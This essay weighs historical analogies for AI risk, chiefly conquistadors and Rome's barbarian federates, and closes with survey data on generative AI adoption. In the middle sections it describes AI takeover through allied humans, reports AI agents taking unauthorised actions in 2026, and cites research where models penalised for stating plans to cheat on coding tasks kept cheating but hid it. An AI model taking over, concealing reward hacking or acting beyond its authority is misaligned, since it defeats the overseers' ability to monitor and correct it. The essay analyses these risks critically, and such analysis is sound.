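The legend of Vortigern can still illustrate the familiar fact that hired soldiers sometimes rebel, but it is much weaker evidence of why they rebel or how quickly, and a forecast about AI depends on those details. In Bede's account, the Saxons arrive with a secret plan. Gildas also accuses them of bad faith, but says they rebelled openly after a quarrel over supplies. Harari's mercenaries change their minds after they see how weak their employers are. If AI were like Bede's Saxons, the best precaution would be to test it for hidden aims before using it. That test would miss an AI like Harari's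 mercenaries, who had no such aim when they arrived.

The story also suits Harari's purpose because Gildas, who first told it, had a similar one. He was preaching against foolish and wicked rulers, so he had a reason to make the invitation look obviously foolish. When a modern writer uses the story to warn about short-sighted leaders, the lesson comes partly from the way Gildas told it.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

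Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier turned to conquests that are much better documented. In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he argued that an AI system could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, that November. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. These men knew little about the places they attacked and often fought their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that his superiors had sent to arrest him.

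The conquistadors' weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, says that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards replaced their metal armour with Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He thinks they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, because the Spanish and Portuguese had much more experience of dealing with unfamiliar peoples than the Aztecs and Incas did.

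He describes military takeover as mainly a way of persuading people to obey. A conqueror does not have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies who help win the next battle, and others submit because they expect everyone else to. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

This kind of feedback can produce the steep part of an S-curve. It also means an AI takeover might look like a conflict among people rather than a war between people and machines. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers rule in practice and use the people who obey them to control the rest.

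### Disease and local enemies

Readers of the 2020 post objected that disease explained much of the Spaniards' success. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac within months of his taking power. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa had just won the civil war that followed. On this view, the Spaniards attacked societies that were already collapsing, so the conquests are weak evidence of what a small force could do to a healthy one.

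Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia. He also argued that even a 90% loss of population would not change his conclusion much, because the conquistadors beat empires about 10,000 times their size and would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. For a while he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that condition after reading three long histories of the conquests.

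The arithmetic is right only if a society that loses nine people in ten keeps a tenth of its power. It may keep far less, because an army whose commanders have died can't use the soldiers it has left. But native populations took most of a century to fall by something like 90%, and the first epidemic killed a much smaller share. It also killed many of the Spaniards' allies. Disease probably made the conquests easier and faster, but nobody can tell from three cases whether the conquests would have failed without it.

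The Portuguese example answers the objection about disease but somewhat weakens the rest of the argument. Afonso captured and fortified ports but left the large inland states alone. His success shows that a small fleet could control sea trade, which is much less than ruling India.

The rivalries in Mexico are a more serious problem for the picture of a tiny force overthrowing an empire. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter points out that native peoples were already looking for allies against each other. The city-state of Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades, and it used Cortés as much as he used it. The Tlaxcalans later had a favoured status under Spanish rule. From their point of view, a very large native army had beaten an old enemy with some foreign help.

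Kokotajlo can accept all this, because local allies are central to his account. But the analogy then implies that an AI system would need its own equivalent of the Tlaxcalans, meaning companies, parties or governments that want to use it against their rivals. Such groups certainly exist. Whether they would keep helping a system that was becoming dangerous to them too depends on present-day politics, and we can't infer it from sixteenth-century Mexico.

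Asked about would-be conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick his successes unfairly, because the Spaniards conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca. That is a good answer for the large empires, but scattered peoples without a capital or an emperor to capture were much harder to conquer.

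Even in Mexico, only the first stage of the conquest was quick. Cortés took the capital in two years, but for a long time the Spaniards ruled through local nobles and collected the tribute that people had paid to the Aztecs. Direct control came much later, and the commenter on Kokotajlo's talk dates the end of the last native rebellion to 1933. A conquest can replace rulers within years, while courts, farms and villages change over generations. Someone who uses the conquistadors as a model for AI should expect the same gap between gaining power and changing how a society works.

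### Miller's catalogue of precedents

In 2026 the economist James Miller, writing with extensive help from AI, published a much longer list of precedents. It covers thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, with historical or biological examples of each. One group is hired forces that turned on their employers. It includes the Saxons in Britain, the Praetorian Guard, which once auctioned the Roman throne, and the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that marched towards Moscow in 2023. Other groups include parasitic fungi that control ants, traders who brightened turmeric with a lead pigment, and banks that became too big to fail.

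Miller wants to show that fears about superintelligence extend patterns we already know. His list does this well, with several clear examples of employers who lost control of stronger servants.

It says much less about how likely such an outcome is, because Miller chose his cases for their bad endings. The chance that a hired force rebels is

rebellions / all hirings

and the catalogue gives only examples for the top of the fraction. Suppose rulers have hired foreign troops 1,000 times. If half of those forces rebelled, there would be 500 examples to choose from. If only 2% did, there would still be about 20, which is plenty for a striking list. We would expect to see a list like Miller's in either case, so it barely helps us choose between a risk of 2% and one of 50%.

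A fair count would have to include the forces that stayed loyal. Swiss guards have protected popes since 1506, and Nepalese Gurkhas have served in the British army for about two centuries. Neither has ever tried to take over the state. Their employers were either much stronger than they were or had other protectors, which suggests that Miller's catalogue would be better used to identify the conditions under which hired forces turn on their employers. Its examples share some conditions. Carthage delayed its mercenaries' wages while it kept them together near the city. The Praetorians controlled access to the emperor, who had no comparable force in Rome to set against them. Such conditions would be useful warning signs for AI as well if loyal forces seldom worked under them, but someone would have to study those forces to find out.

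The catalogue gives almost no guidance on timing, because the time before a force turned on its rulers varies too much for an average to be meaningful. The Byzantine emperor hired the Catalan Company, a band of mercenaries, in 1303 and was at war with it two years later. Sudan's government set up the Rapid Support Forces in 2013, and they went to war with its army in 2023. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave soldiers, first killed a sultan about 250 years after the corps began.

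Adding more kinds of example doesn't solve the problem. A fungus in an ant's body and a bank that no government dares to close have different causes, and an AI system could resemble one without resembling the other. The entry on Britain also repeats the traditional story without mentioning the mixed cemeteries. Readers can't easily tell the solid cases from the weak ones in a list this long.

### Losing control without a conqueror

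*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI system tries to take it. The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms have to pay workers and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

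If AI does this work more cheaply, the need disappears. A firm that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one where a person checks each decision. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the process.

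People might stay rich in absolute terms while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't meet their basic needs. Neither outcome requires a rebellion, because an AI system that did exactly what its owner asked could contribute to both. Making each system obedient would therefore not be enough to prevent them.

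Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI breaks with the past, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people with more complex work. Even the cruellest regimes needed human workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. People have never lived in an economy that did not need them, so Kulveit and colleagues have no precedent to point to. They still use the past as evidence that mutual need has kept institutions on people's side. Historians can test this causal claim. States with large oil revenues offer a partial test, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Many political scientists think that this makes them less democratic, though Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, is a well-known exception.

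The pace of gradual disempowerment would be closer to that of electric motors than to that of Cortés's conquest. It can proceed only as fast as firms and governments hand over work to AI, so whatever delays diffusion also delays disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the handover, but electric motors took decades to spread even though factory owners competed with each other. Conquest could be faster, because a conqueror doesn't have to wait for the slowest institutions to adopt anything.

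### Is AI a tool or an actor?

Those who see AI as a tool reply that people decide how much agency it has. A language model on its own produces text when someone asks for it. It becomes an agent when a developer writes software that feeds its output back to it, connects it to other programs, gives it passwords and lets it run for hours without supervision. A company can decline to take any of these steps. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a map application as a model for safe AI. The application works out the best route and displays it, and a person drives. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, also treat it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

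AI systems differ from the Saxons Vortigern hired, who already had their own weapons, families and ambitions. An AI system does not exist until its developers train it, and people give it access to the world and can withdraw that access. Saxon reinforcements came from a homeland that Vortigern did not control, whereas more copies of an AI system need more computers, which somebody owns and pays for.

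But even if agency is a choice, it is unclear who will make it. If agents are more profitable than tools that wait for instructions, a cautious company may lose customers to a bolder one, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Companies could then end up building agents even though few of them wanted to. Developers also have less control over what an agent does than over whether to build one. They train it on examples and rewards, and it may pursue a goal in ways they did not foresee.

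In 2026 AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. This counts against the idea that AI is as passive as a knife, and it supports Harari's point that an employer can't take obedience for granted. It does not show that the agents wanted power, shared a cause or had aims that outlasted their task. People had also chosen to build them as agents and give them the means to act, so someone who sees AI as a tool can explain the same events as failures of design and supervision.

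An unauthorised action does not by itself make AI spread faster. A Saxon who seized a farm could live on its harvest and send for his relatives, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a computer may lose its access as soon as the owner notices. The comparison with conquest would be much stronger if agents could use what they gained to get more computers, money or human helpers, and then use those to gain still more, as Cortés did with each new ally.

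## What the Romans did about barbarian invasion, and where the comparison fails

Vortigern's bargain with the Saxons followed Roman custom. During the last century of the western empire, its emperors admitted barbarian peoples, hired them, paid them to keep away and fought them, often all four with the same people. James Miller's catalogue, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, leaves out the Goths who crossed the Danube in 376. They are a better case than the Saxons in Britain, though, because people who lived through the events recorded them, along with some of the emperors' reasons.

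### How emperors used barbarians

"Barbarian" was a Roman word for outsiders in general, and many of them had traded with the empire or served in its army for generations. An emperor could recruit them one by one into regular units under Roman officers. Some rose to high office. Stilicho, whose father was a Vandal, ran the western government from 395 to 408.

An emperor could also pay a foreign king to keep the peace, which often cost less than a war. The eastern empire's payments to Attila the Hun peaked at 2,100 pounds of gold a year, from 447. By comparison, the richest senators in Rome reportedly drew 4,000 pounds of gold a year from their estates.

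Land grants suited refugees and defeated enemies. Officials normally scattered a group's families among provinces short of farmers and kept troops nearby while they did it. The settlers supplied recruits, and most of them blended in within a generation or two.

Under a treaty, federates stayed together as a whole people or war band and fought for Rome under their own leaders in return for pay, food or land. The emperor got an experienced army at once, without having to train it or find officers, but its soldiers obeyed their own king first.

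### From the Danube to Aquitaine, 376–418

In the summer of 376, two groups of Goths fleeing the Huns reached the Danube and asked for asylum. Valens, the eastern emperor, was hundreds of miles away in Antioch, preparing for war with Persia. He let one group in and refused the other. The soldier and historian Ammianus Marcellinus wrote that courtiers congratulated Valens on his luck, because he would gain recruits and the provinces could send him gold instead of men. The historian Peter Heather doubts that Valens had much choice. In the dialogue *The Fall of Rome* (Ward-Perkins and Heather, 2005), he calls the decision an attempt to make the best of an impossible situation.

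Local officers then ruined the plan. According to Ammianus, they traded dogs to the hungry Goths as food, taking one slave for each dog. Early in 377 a Roman general tried to get rid of the Gothic leaders at a dinner, and the Goths revolted. The second group had meanwhile crossed the river, because the troops who should have stopped it were escorting the first. On 9 August 378 Valens attacked near Adrianople without waiting for the western army that was coming to help him. He and about two-thirds of his men died in the battle.

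His successor, Theodosius, failed for years to defeat the Goths and made peace in 382. The text of the treaty has not survived, but speeches from the time suggest that the Goths received land in the Balkans, kept their own leaders and promised soldiers. The court orator Themistius asked whether it was better to fill Thrace with corpses or with farmers. The question was reasonable, because the government had lost an army and needed both recruits and taxes. In 394 Theodosius used thousands of Goths to defeat a western usurper. The Goths suffered heavy losses, and one of their commanders, Alaric, rebelled the following year.

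Alaric wanted a senior Roman command, regular pay and food for his followers. The eastern and western governments each gave him a post when they needed him against the other. Stilicho took troops from the Rhine to defend Italy. Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the river on the last day of 406, or of 405 according to some historians, and a usurper from Britain soon took over much of Gaul.

In 408 Stilicho persuaded the Senate to pay Alaric 4,000 pounds of gold, equal to the yearly income of one very rich senator. The emperor Honorius had Stilicho executed that summer. Roman soldiers who wanted to be rid of the barbarian troops serving Rome then murdered those troops' wives and children in Italian towns. The troops went over to Alaric, 30,000 of them according to one ancient account.

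Alaric later cut his demands to a poor frontier region and some grain. Honorius refused, and on 24 August 410 Alaric's men entered Rome and looted it for three days. In ACOUP's *Rome*, a series on how bad the fall of the West was, the military historian Bret Devereaux stresses that Alaric was a Roman commander who wanted supplies and recognition from the emperor and did not want to destroy the empire.

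Alaric died soon afterwards, and his Goths moved on to Gaul and Spain. A Roman blockade starved them into a new treaty in 416. They then fought for Rome against the Vandals and Alans in Spain, and beat them so badly that the surviving Vandals and Alans united under one king. In 418 the western government settled the Goths, who had just proved useful, in Aquitaine, a part of south-western Gaul a long way from Italy.

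### Africa and the end of the western government, 439–476

The Vandals and Alans crossed from Spain to North Africa in 429. A treaty in 435 left them some of the poorer land, but in 439 their king, Geiseric, took Carthage by surprise. The region around Carthage had steadily supplied Rome with grain and oil. *Settlement and Taxes* (2013) points out that the crops and most of the skilled people stayed in Africa after the conquest, so the Vandals gained the resources Rome lost.

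The eastern and western governments gathered a force in Sicily to recover the city. In 441 Attila and his brother Bleda attacked the Balkans, and Constantinople called its troops home. According to a timeline from Oxford University Press (2014), the West then had to recognise Geiseric's conquest and accept a weaker army because it had lost the revenue.

The two governments tried again in 468 with a huge fleet. The historian Procopius later wrote that it cost 130,000 pounds of gold. Geiseric asked for a five-day truce, waited for the wind to change and sent burning ships into the Roman fleet. The West could not afford another attempt. In 476 barbarian soldiers in Italy demanded land like that given to federates elsewhere. When the government refused, they made an officer named Odoacer their king, and he deposed the emperor, a boy called Romulus.

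Odoacer offered to rule Italy under the eastern emperor. In *Why Did Rome Fall?*, the classicist Lea Niccolai imagines people in Constantinople at the time laughing at a traveller who announces that the Roman Empire has ended.

### How lost land became lost soldiers

Heather's explanation of the collapse starts with how the empire funded its army. Most of the empire's wealth came from farming, and land taxes paid for its professional soldiers. Farm output could not rise quickly in an emergency, and the wars with Persia in the third century had already used up most of the spare revenue. An enemy who took or ravaged a province therefore cut the army's budget for years. The army shrank and lost more land, which cut its budget again.

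In his contribution to *Why Did Rome Fall?*, Heather estimates that by 425 the West had lost half of its central field army and was getting no revenue from a quarter of its provinces. The army's budget may therefore have fallen by more than a quarter. For example, if those provinces had paid a quarter of all taxes, the army took two-thirds of the total, and the government could not cut its other costs, military spending would have had to fall by 37.5%.

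Laws from the 440s support him. The emperor Valentinian III introduced a sales tax and admitted that existing revenue could not feed and clothe even the soldiers he already had. In 445 he cut taxes to an eighth of their old level in two African provinces that the Vandals had damaged. Heather's 2005 book on the fall of the empire puts the lost revenue at 106,200 gold coins a year. An infantryman cost about six coins a year, so the money would have paid for nearly 18,000 men.

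A simple model, which is not Heather's own, helps explain why a state can survive one loss of this kind and not another. Suppose each loss of revenue weakens the army enough to cause a further loss g times as large. An initial loss L then grows to

L + gL + g²L + … = L/(1 − g), if g is less than 1

If a state loses 10% of its revenue and each loss causes another half as large (g = 0.5), it ends up 20% poorer and survives. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until almost nothing is left. Heather in effect claims that g rose above 1 in the West sometime after 405. Nobody can measure g, but the laws of the 440s are what we would expect if he is right.

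The estimate of army losses is weaker evidence that barbarians were to blame. It relies on an official list of regiments, which can show that old units had disappeared but not who destroyed them. Romans also killed many Roman soldiers in the civil wars of those years.

### What historians disagree about

In *Barbarians and Romans* (1980), Walter Goffart gave a much gentler account of the settlements, arguing that federates in places such as Aquitaine received a share of the taxes while Roman landowners kept their estates. This would explain why so few landowners seem to have protested. He called the fall of the West "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand", a description that Heather quotes and rejects.

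Goffart's theory about taxes is easier to combine with Heather's mechanism than their quarrel suggests. Taxes that go directly to federates still pay for soldiers as long as the federates fight for Rome. The government loses the money only when it can no longer make them obey, which took decades in Aquitaine. The Goths there helped a Roman general stop Attila in 451 and didn't begin to conquer most of the rest of southern Gaul for themselves until the 460s.

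Heather and Ward-Perkins think the process was mostly violent. Ward-Perkins calls the idea of settlement by invitation the "tea party at the Roman vicarage" theory, and Heather says the empire used all its strength to oppose every immigration after the first, in 376. Heather's claim fits the Rhine crossing well but Aquitaine less well, because the government chose to settle the Goths there, though only after failing for 40 years to get rid of them.

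Guy Halsall, in *Barbarian Migrations and the Roman West* (2007), looks for the main causes inside the empire. As ACOUP summarises his view, people loyal to the empire pulled it apart while competing for position, because they could not imagine that it would end. There is plenty of evidence for this. In 454 Valentinian III killed Aetius, the general who had stopped Attila, and Aetius's supporters killed Valentinian the next year. In 461, after Majorian's reforms had offended the senators, his own general killed him. He was the last western emperor with a serious chance of restoring the empire.

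Some historians blame Rome's treatment of newcomers. Devereaux thinks its catastrophic mistake was to keep the Goths permanently apart instead of absorbing them, as it had earlier peoples. In *Why Did Rome Fall?*, Douglas Boin similarly argues that politicians preferred giving up territory to giving outsiders legal equality. Heather would answer that the groups had become too strong to absorb. Another invasion gives some support to both sides. In 406 Stilicho defeated a large force under the Gothic leader Radagaisus and drafted about 12,000 of its best fighters into his own army, so Rome could still absorb barbarians that it had beaten first. But many of these men seem to have joined Alaric after the massacres of 408.

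These explanations overlap a good deal. Civil wars could have let the barbarians in, and the loss of tax revenue could then have made recovery impossible. How the empire fell is also a separate question from how much people suffered. Language and religion changed little at first, which supports historians who stress continuity, but archaeology supports those who stress decline. ACOUP cites a survey near Rome, used by Ward-Perkins, in which the number of inhabited sites fell by three-quarters. It also cites an estimate that Italy did not regain its Roman population until about 1250. Some of the drop in sites reflects a switch to wooden buildings, which leave fewer traces, and in much of the West the decline had started before the Goths crossed the Danube.

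In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt listed 210 causes that people had proposed for Rome's fall, so many that almost anyone can find a Roman warning that suits the present. UnHerd (2023) complained that journalists had compared Rome's collapse with climate change, Covid and inflation. The list also shows how little agreement there is about what needs explaining. Devereaux (2021), in *The Queen's Latin or Who Were the Romans, Part V*, compares an empire to a bridge. Gravity pulls on a bridge from the day it opens, so it is more useful to ask what had been holding it up than why it fell. In the West, taxes and a loyal army had done much to hold the empire together.

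### Why the eastern empire survived

The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, which is a problem for any single-cause explanation of the West's fall. Like the West, it was Christian, heavily taxed and bureaucratic, and it employed barbarian generals. The Goths defeated an eastern emperor at Adrianople, in the East, and settled on eastern land under the treaty of 382, so admitting them can't have been enough to destroy an empire.

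Persia cannot explain the difference by itself either. Heather says that about a third of Rome's forces always had to face the Persian frontier, but that burden fell mainly on the East, which survived. The Persian threat partly explains why the East sent the West so little help.

Ward-Perkins thinks the East was lucky in its geography. A narrow strip of sea separated its richest provinces, in Asia Minor and the Near East, from the barbarians in the Balkans. Invaders could ravage the Balkans repeatedly without reaching most of the people who paid for the army. This supports Heather's mechanism, because the East lost battles and land but kept most of its taxes. It could therefore raise new troops and pay subsidies to Attila, and its g in the model above stayed below 1.

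However, the East survived partly because its enemies went west, so the two halves of the empire are not independent cases. Alaric moved to Italy after years of plundering the Balkans, and Attila attacked Gaul in 451 after the East had stopped paying him. The East was also richer and, for much of the fifth century, at peace with Persia. With so many differences between the two halves, comparing them can rule out a simple explanation but can't show which difference mattered most.

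### The barbarians and AI, feature by feature

Mary Hesse's terms help to sort the likenesses from the differences:

| Feature | Barbarians and Rome | AI today | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Federates replaced lost Roman soldiers | Firms and governments hand work to AI | Positive in part |
| Reaction to defences | Groups merged and learned Roman tactics | Training against a fault can hide it | Positive in part |
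| Speed of response | Final attempt to retake Carthage came 29 years after its loss | Laws take years, new models months | Positive in part |
| Date of defeat | Still disputed | Nobody has defined one | Positive |
| Origin | Peoples with their own history | Companies build and sell it | Negative |
| Growth in numbers | Births, migration and alliances | Copying, limited by computers | Negative |
| Unity | Many rival peoples | Many copies, rival companies | Neutral |
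| Evidence | Mostly Roman writers | Logs, company reports, outside tests | Negative |

Rome's dependence on its federates is a better comparison for governments than for firms. Rome could not replace its federates because it had lost the taxes that would have paid for other soldiers. A firm that gives work to AI keeps its revenue, so it could usually go back to employing people if it could still find enough with the right skills. But many governments rely heavily on taxes on wages, so if AI replaced a large part of the workforce, it would reduce the revenue of the states that have to control it. Unlike Rome, which could not tax Geiseric, these states can tax the companies that own the AI systems.

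Heather argues that living next to a large, aggressive empire like Rome pushes its neighbours to form bigger societies that can resist it. Barbarian groups kept merging after they crossed the frontier. More than half a dozen entered the empire, and by 440, according to his account for History News Network, they had become two, the Visigoths in Gaul and the Vandals in Africa. Each combined three groups of over 10,000 warriors.

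Some AI systems have adapted to controls in a limited way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentions an OpenAI paper about models that worked out in their written reasoning how to cheat on coding tasks. When the researchers penalised models for writing down such plans, the models often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The likeness to the Goths is real, but the models changed because of training that people had designed, while the Goths merged for their own reasons.

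Slow communication explains very little of the 29 years between the fall of Carthage and Rome's last attempt to recover it. Most things in the empire moved at about 20 miles a day, as Heather notes, so an army 1,000 miles away needed 50 days to arrive. The two Roman governments were busy with the Huns, usurpers and each other, and Valens lost at Adrianople by moving too soon. The governments also used Alaric against each other, much as Tlaxcala later used Cortés against the Aztecs. The comparison therefore supports a worry about rivalry more than one about slow institutions.

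Historians disagree about when Rome fell. Ward-Perkins does not think 476 was very significant, because the emperor had almost no power by then. Heather defends the date because the events of 468 to 476 ended any attempt to hold the West together. Michele Salzman prefers to date the fall by the end of Rome's civic institutions, and notes that the last recorded meeting of the Senate was in 603. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be equally hard to date, so people may not notice when it has become too late to reverse.

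The clearest difference is that companies create AI and profit from selling it, which gives them reasons to spread it quickly. Roman trade, gifts and alliances made some barbarian kings more powerful, but nobody created the Goths or had a similar reason to spread them through the provinces. Governments can also regulate AI companies, while Valens had no comparable group to regulate when he faced a crowd of refugees.

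Copying widens the difference in speed further. A group that lost 10,000 warriors needed about 20 years to raise more, unless it could find allies, while a company with enough computers can start 10,000 copies of a model within hours.

It is unclear whether those copies would act together. Rome survived for decades by using one people against another. Patel thinks AI systems would cooperate more easily because they are copies of each other and can deal with each other with little effort. Ege Erdil, one of his two guests, doubts that "all AI" is a natural group, and asks why young people don't band together against everyone else. Copies of one model may have the same faults but no common plan, and systems from rival companies may have little in common.

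Patel's other guest, Tamay Besiroglu, argues that different aims are not enough to cause a war, because both sides usually do better by negotiating. Patel answers that people could still lose control through a peaceful settlement. The Roman treaties of 382, 418 and 442 fit his answer well. Each avoided a war that would have been damaging to both sides, but left an armed people inside the empire that the government could not easily remove. The treaties are not evidence that such bargains always fail, because the balance of power also moved against Rome for other reasons.

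Finally, historians know the barbarians mainly through people who feared, employed or looked down on them. No Gothic account of the Danube crossing survives, so nobody can say with confidence what the Goths planned in 376. Evidence about AI is far more plentiful, and researchers can rerun the same model to check its behavior, but much of that evidence comes from the companies that sell the models.

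### What a century-long collapse implies about pace

Heather begins *Visigoths and the fall of Rome* by noting that the last emperor in Rome fell exactly a hundred years after the Goths asked for asylum. That span is partly the author's choice. When a reader asked why his book stopped in 476, he replied that the period was "too good a framing to lose", and then gave more serious reasons. The collapse took about 70 years if counted from the Rhine crossing, and 227 if counted from the Danube crossing to Salzman's end date. Fierce Network's *Failing infrastructure is an ominous symptom of an empire in decline*, an opinion piece predicting that AI will speed up America's decline, puts Rome's decline at about 500 years.

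Even an agreed figure would not transfer to AI. The pace of marching armies, yearly harvests and the time it takes children to become soldiers all limited the speed of events in the fifth century, and none of them limits software. We can't shorten the century in proportion either, because modern life has not sped up evenly. A message that once took weeks to travel from Italy to Constantinople now takes less than a second, but governments still pass a budget once a year.

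The order of events in Rome is a slightly more useful comparison than how long they took. Rome's losses came in bursts, separated by long periods when its arrangements seemed to work. In 394 the treaty with the Goths was 12 years old and had just helped Theodosius win a civil war, so a Roman would have had good reason to call it a success. Several quiet years after a government comes to rely on AI would be similarly weak evidence that the arrangement is stable. They would not be evidence of hidden danger either, since many earlier barbarian settlements stayed peaceful permanently.

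Rome's use of federates also suggests that an emergency can lead a state to adopt something risky sooner. Theodosius accepted the Goths as federates just four years after they had killed his predecessor, because he could neither defeat them nor quickly replace the army they had destroyed. Kokotajlo expects rivalry between the United States and China to speed up the adoption of AI in a similar way.

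## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

The speed of AI's spread can be compared numerically with that of the computer and the internet, but not with the fall of Rome. The US government has surveyed people about computers since 1984 and about the internet since 2001, and economists now ask about AI in almost the same words. Bick, Blandin and Deming concluded in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that Americans had adopted generative AI faster than either earlier technology. People who expect rapid change often cite this result. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, and think AI may even have spread much more slowly than the personal computer.

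### What the American surveys measure

The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which now polls about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. Bick and colleagues modelled it on the Current Population Survey, the source of the monthly unemployment rate. In 1984 that survey began asking workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that his team kept the order of the old questions and replaced the older technologies with generative AI. Respondents first read a definition that gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples.

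The respondents belong to a commercial panel of about 15 million people who take online surveys for small payments, so they are not a random sample. The survey company picks people to match the population on traits such as age, education and income, and the economists then weight the answers to correct the remaining differences. Panel members might still be unusually keen on AI. The Pew Research Center's survey provides a check, because it recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents under 65 had used ChatGPT, while 29% of Bick and colleagues' respondents said later that year that they used it. The two figures are not fully comparable, because use was growing and Pew counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, but they give no sign that the online panel greatly exaggerates use.

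The table combines Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* with their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Survey wave | Adults who use generative AI | Workers who use it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
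| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

The 2024 figures are higher than the widely reported 40% because Bick and colleagues later raised their estimate for late 2024 to 45%. The revision equals about six months of growth. Comparing the old 2024 figure with the new one for 2026 gives a rise of 22 percentage points instead of 17.

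AI use grew fastest at the beginning. It went from almost nothing to 45% of adults in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, then gained 17 points in the next 21 months. Use at work, by contrast, hardly changed between August 2024 and May 2025, then rose by 10 points in a year.

In their original comparison, Bick and colleagues found that nearly all of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work. In late 2024, 34% of adults used AI outside their jobs, while 5% had used a computer at home in 1984. Use at work was roughly level, with about 27% of workers using AI two years after ChatGPT's release and 25% using a computer three years after IBM launched its PC.

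AI is now ahead at work too. In later rounds of the government survey, about 37% of workers used a computer in 1989 and 47% in 1993. Computers took about 12 years from 1981 to reach the level AI reached in three and a half. The lead is probably larger than that, because the 1984 figure also counts people who used terminals connected to mainframes, which many offices had before they had personal computers.

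### Low prices and light use

Soon after the survey paper appeared, Narayanan called it a "hype case study" because the 40% figure would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month (Fortune, 2024). In their essay on AI as a normal technology, he and Kapoor objected that the comparison with the computer leaves out the computer's much higher price and how many hours people spend using each technology.

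IBM's first PC cost $1,565 without a monitor or a disk drive, which is more than $5,000 in today's money. Its buyers must have expected a good deal from it, while people who open a free chatbot may expect very little. Bick and colleagues accept that equal rates of use need not mean equal benefits, but they also point out that a low price can make a technology spread faster. The price difference is therefore a good reason to doubt that 62% of adults value AI highly. It doesn't cast doubt on AI's rapid spread, which it partly explains.

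The objection about price is also weaker for use at work, because office workers in the 1980s did not buy their own computers. The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose by 14 percentage points in the 18 months from November 2024 to May 2026, while the share using computers rose by about 12 points in the five years after 1984. Employers did have to buy those computers, so price probably explains some of this difference as well.

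Hours of use are a more serious problem for the comparison. Narayanan cites a range of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which is out of date. Bick and colleagues now put the 2024 range at 1% to 7%, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours assisted by AI grew from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure equals about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers.

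Most of this growth came from new users. The share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, dividing the share of hours by the share of users implies that weekly users spent about 15% of their working time using AI in 2024 and 16% in 2026. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more, but these figures show only a small increase.

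We can't make the same calculation for 1984, because the government did not ask how long people spent at their computers. But a quarter of workers used a computer then, so if they spent a quarter of their working time on it, or ten hours a week, computers took up 6.25% of all work hours. AI's share is now almost exactly the same at a similar age. Many early computer users were secretaries and other office staff, who may well have spent more than ten hours a week at a keyboard. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore still be right that AI is behind the computer in hours, even though it is clearly ahead in users.

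How much workers gain from those hours is even less certain. Bick and colleagues ask users how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The answers imply a saving of 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6%. In their 2024 paper, they estimated that a saving of 1.4% could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, a saving of 2.2% would raise productivity by about 1.7%, or half a percentage point for each year since ChatGPT's release. That would be a large effect for such a new technology, but people are poor judges of how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

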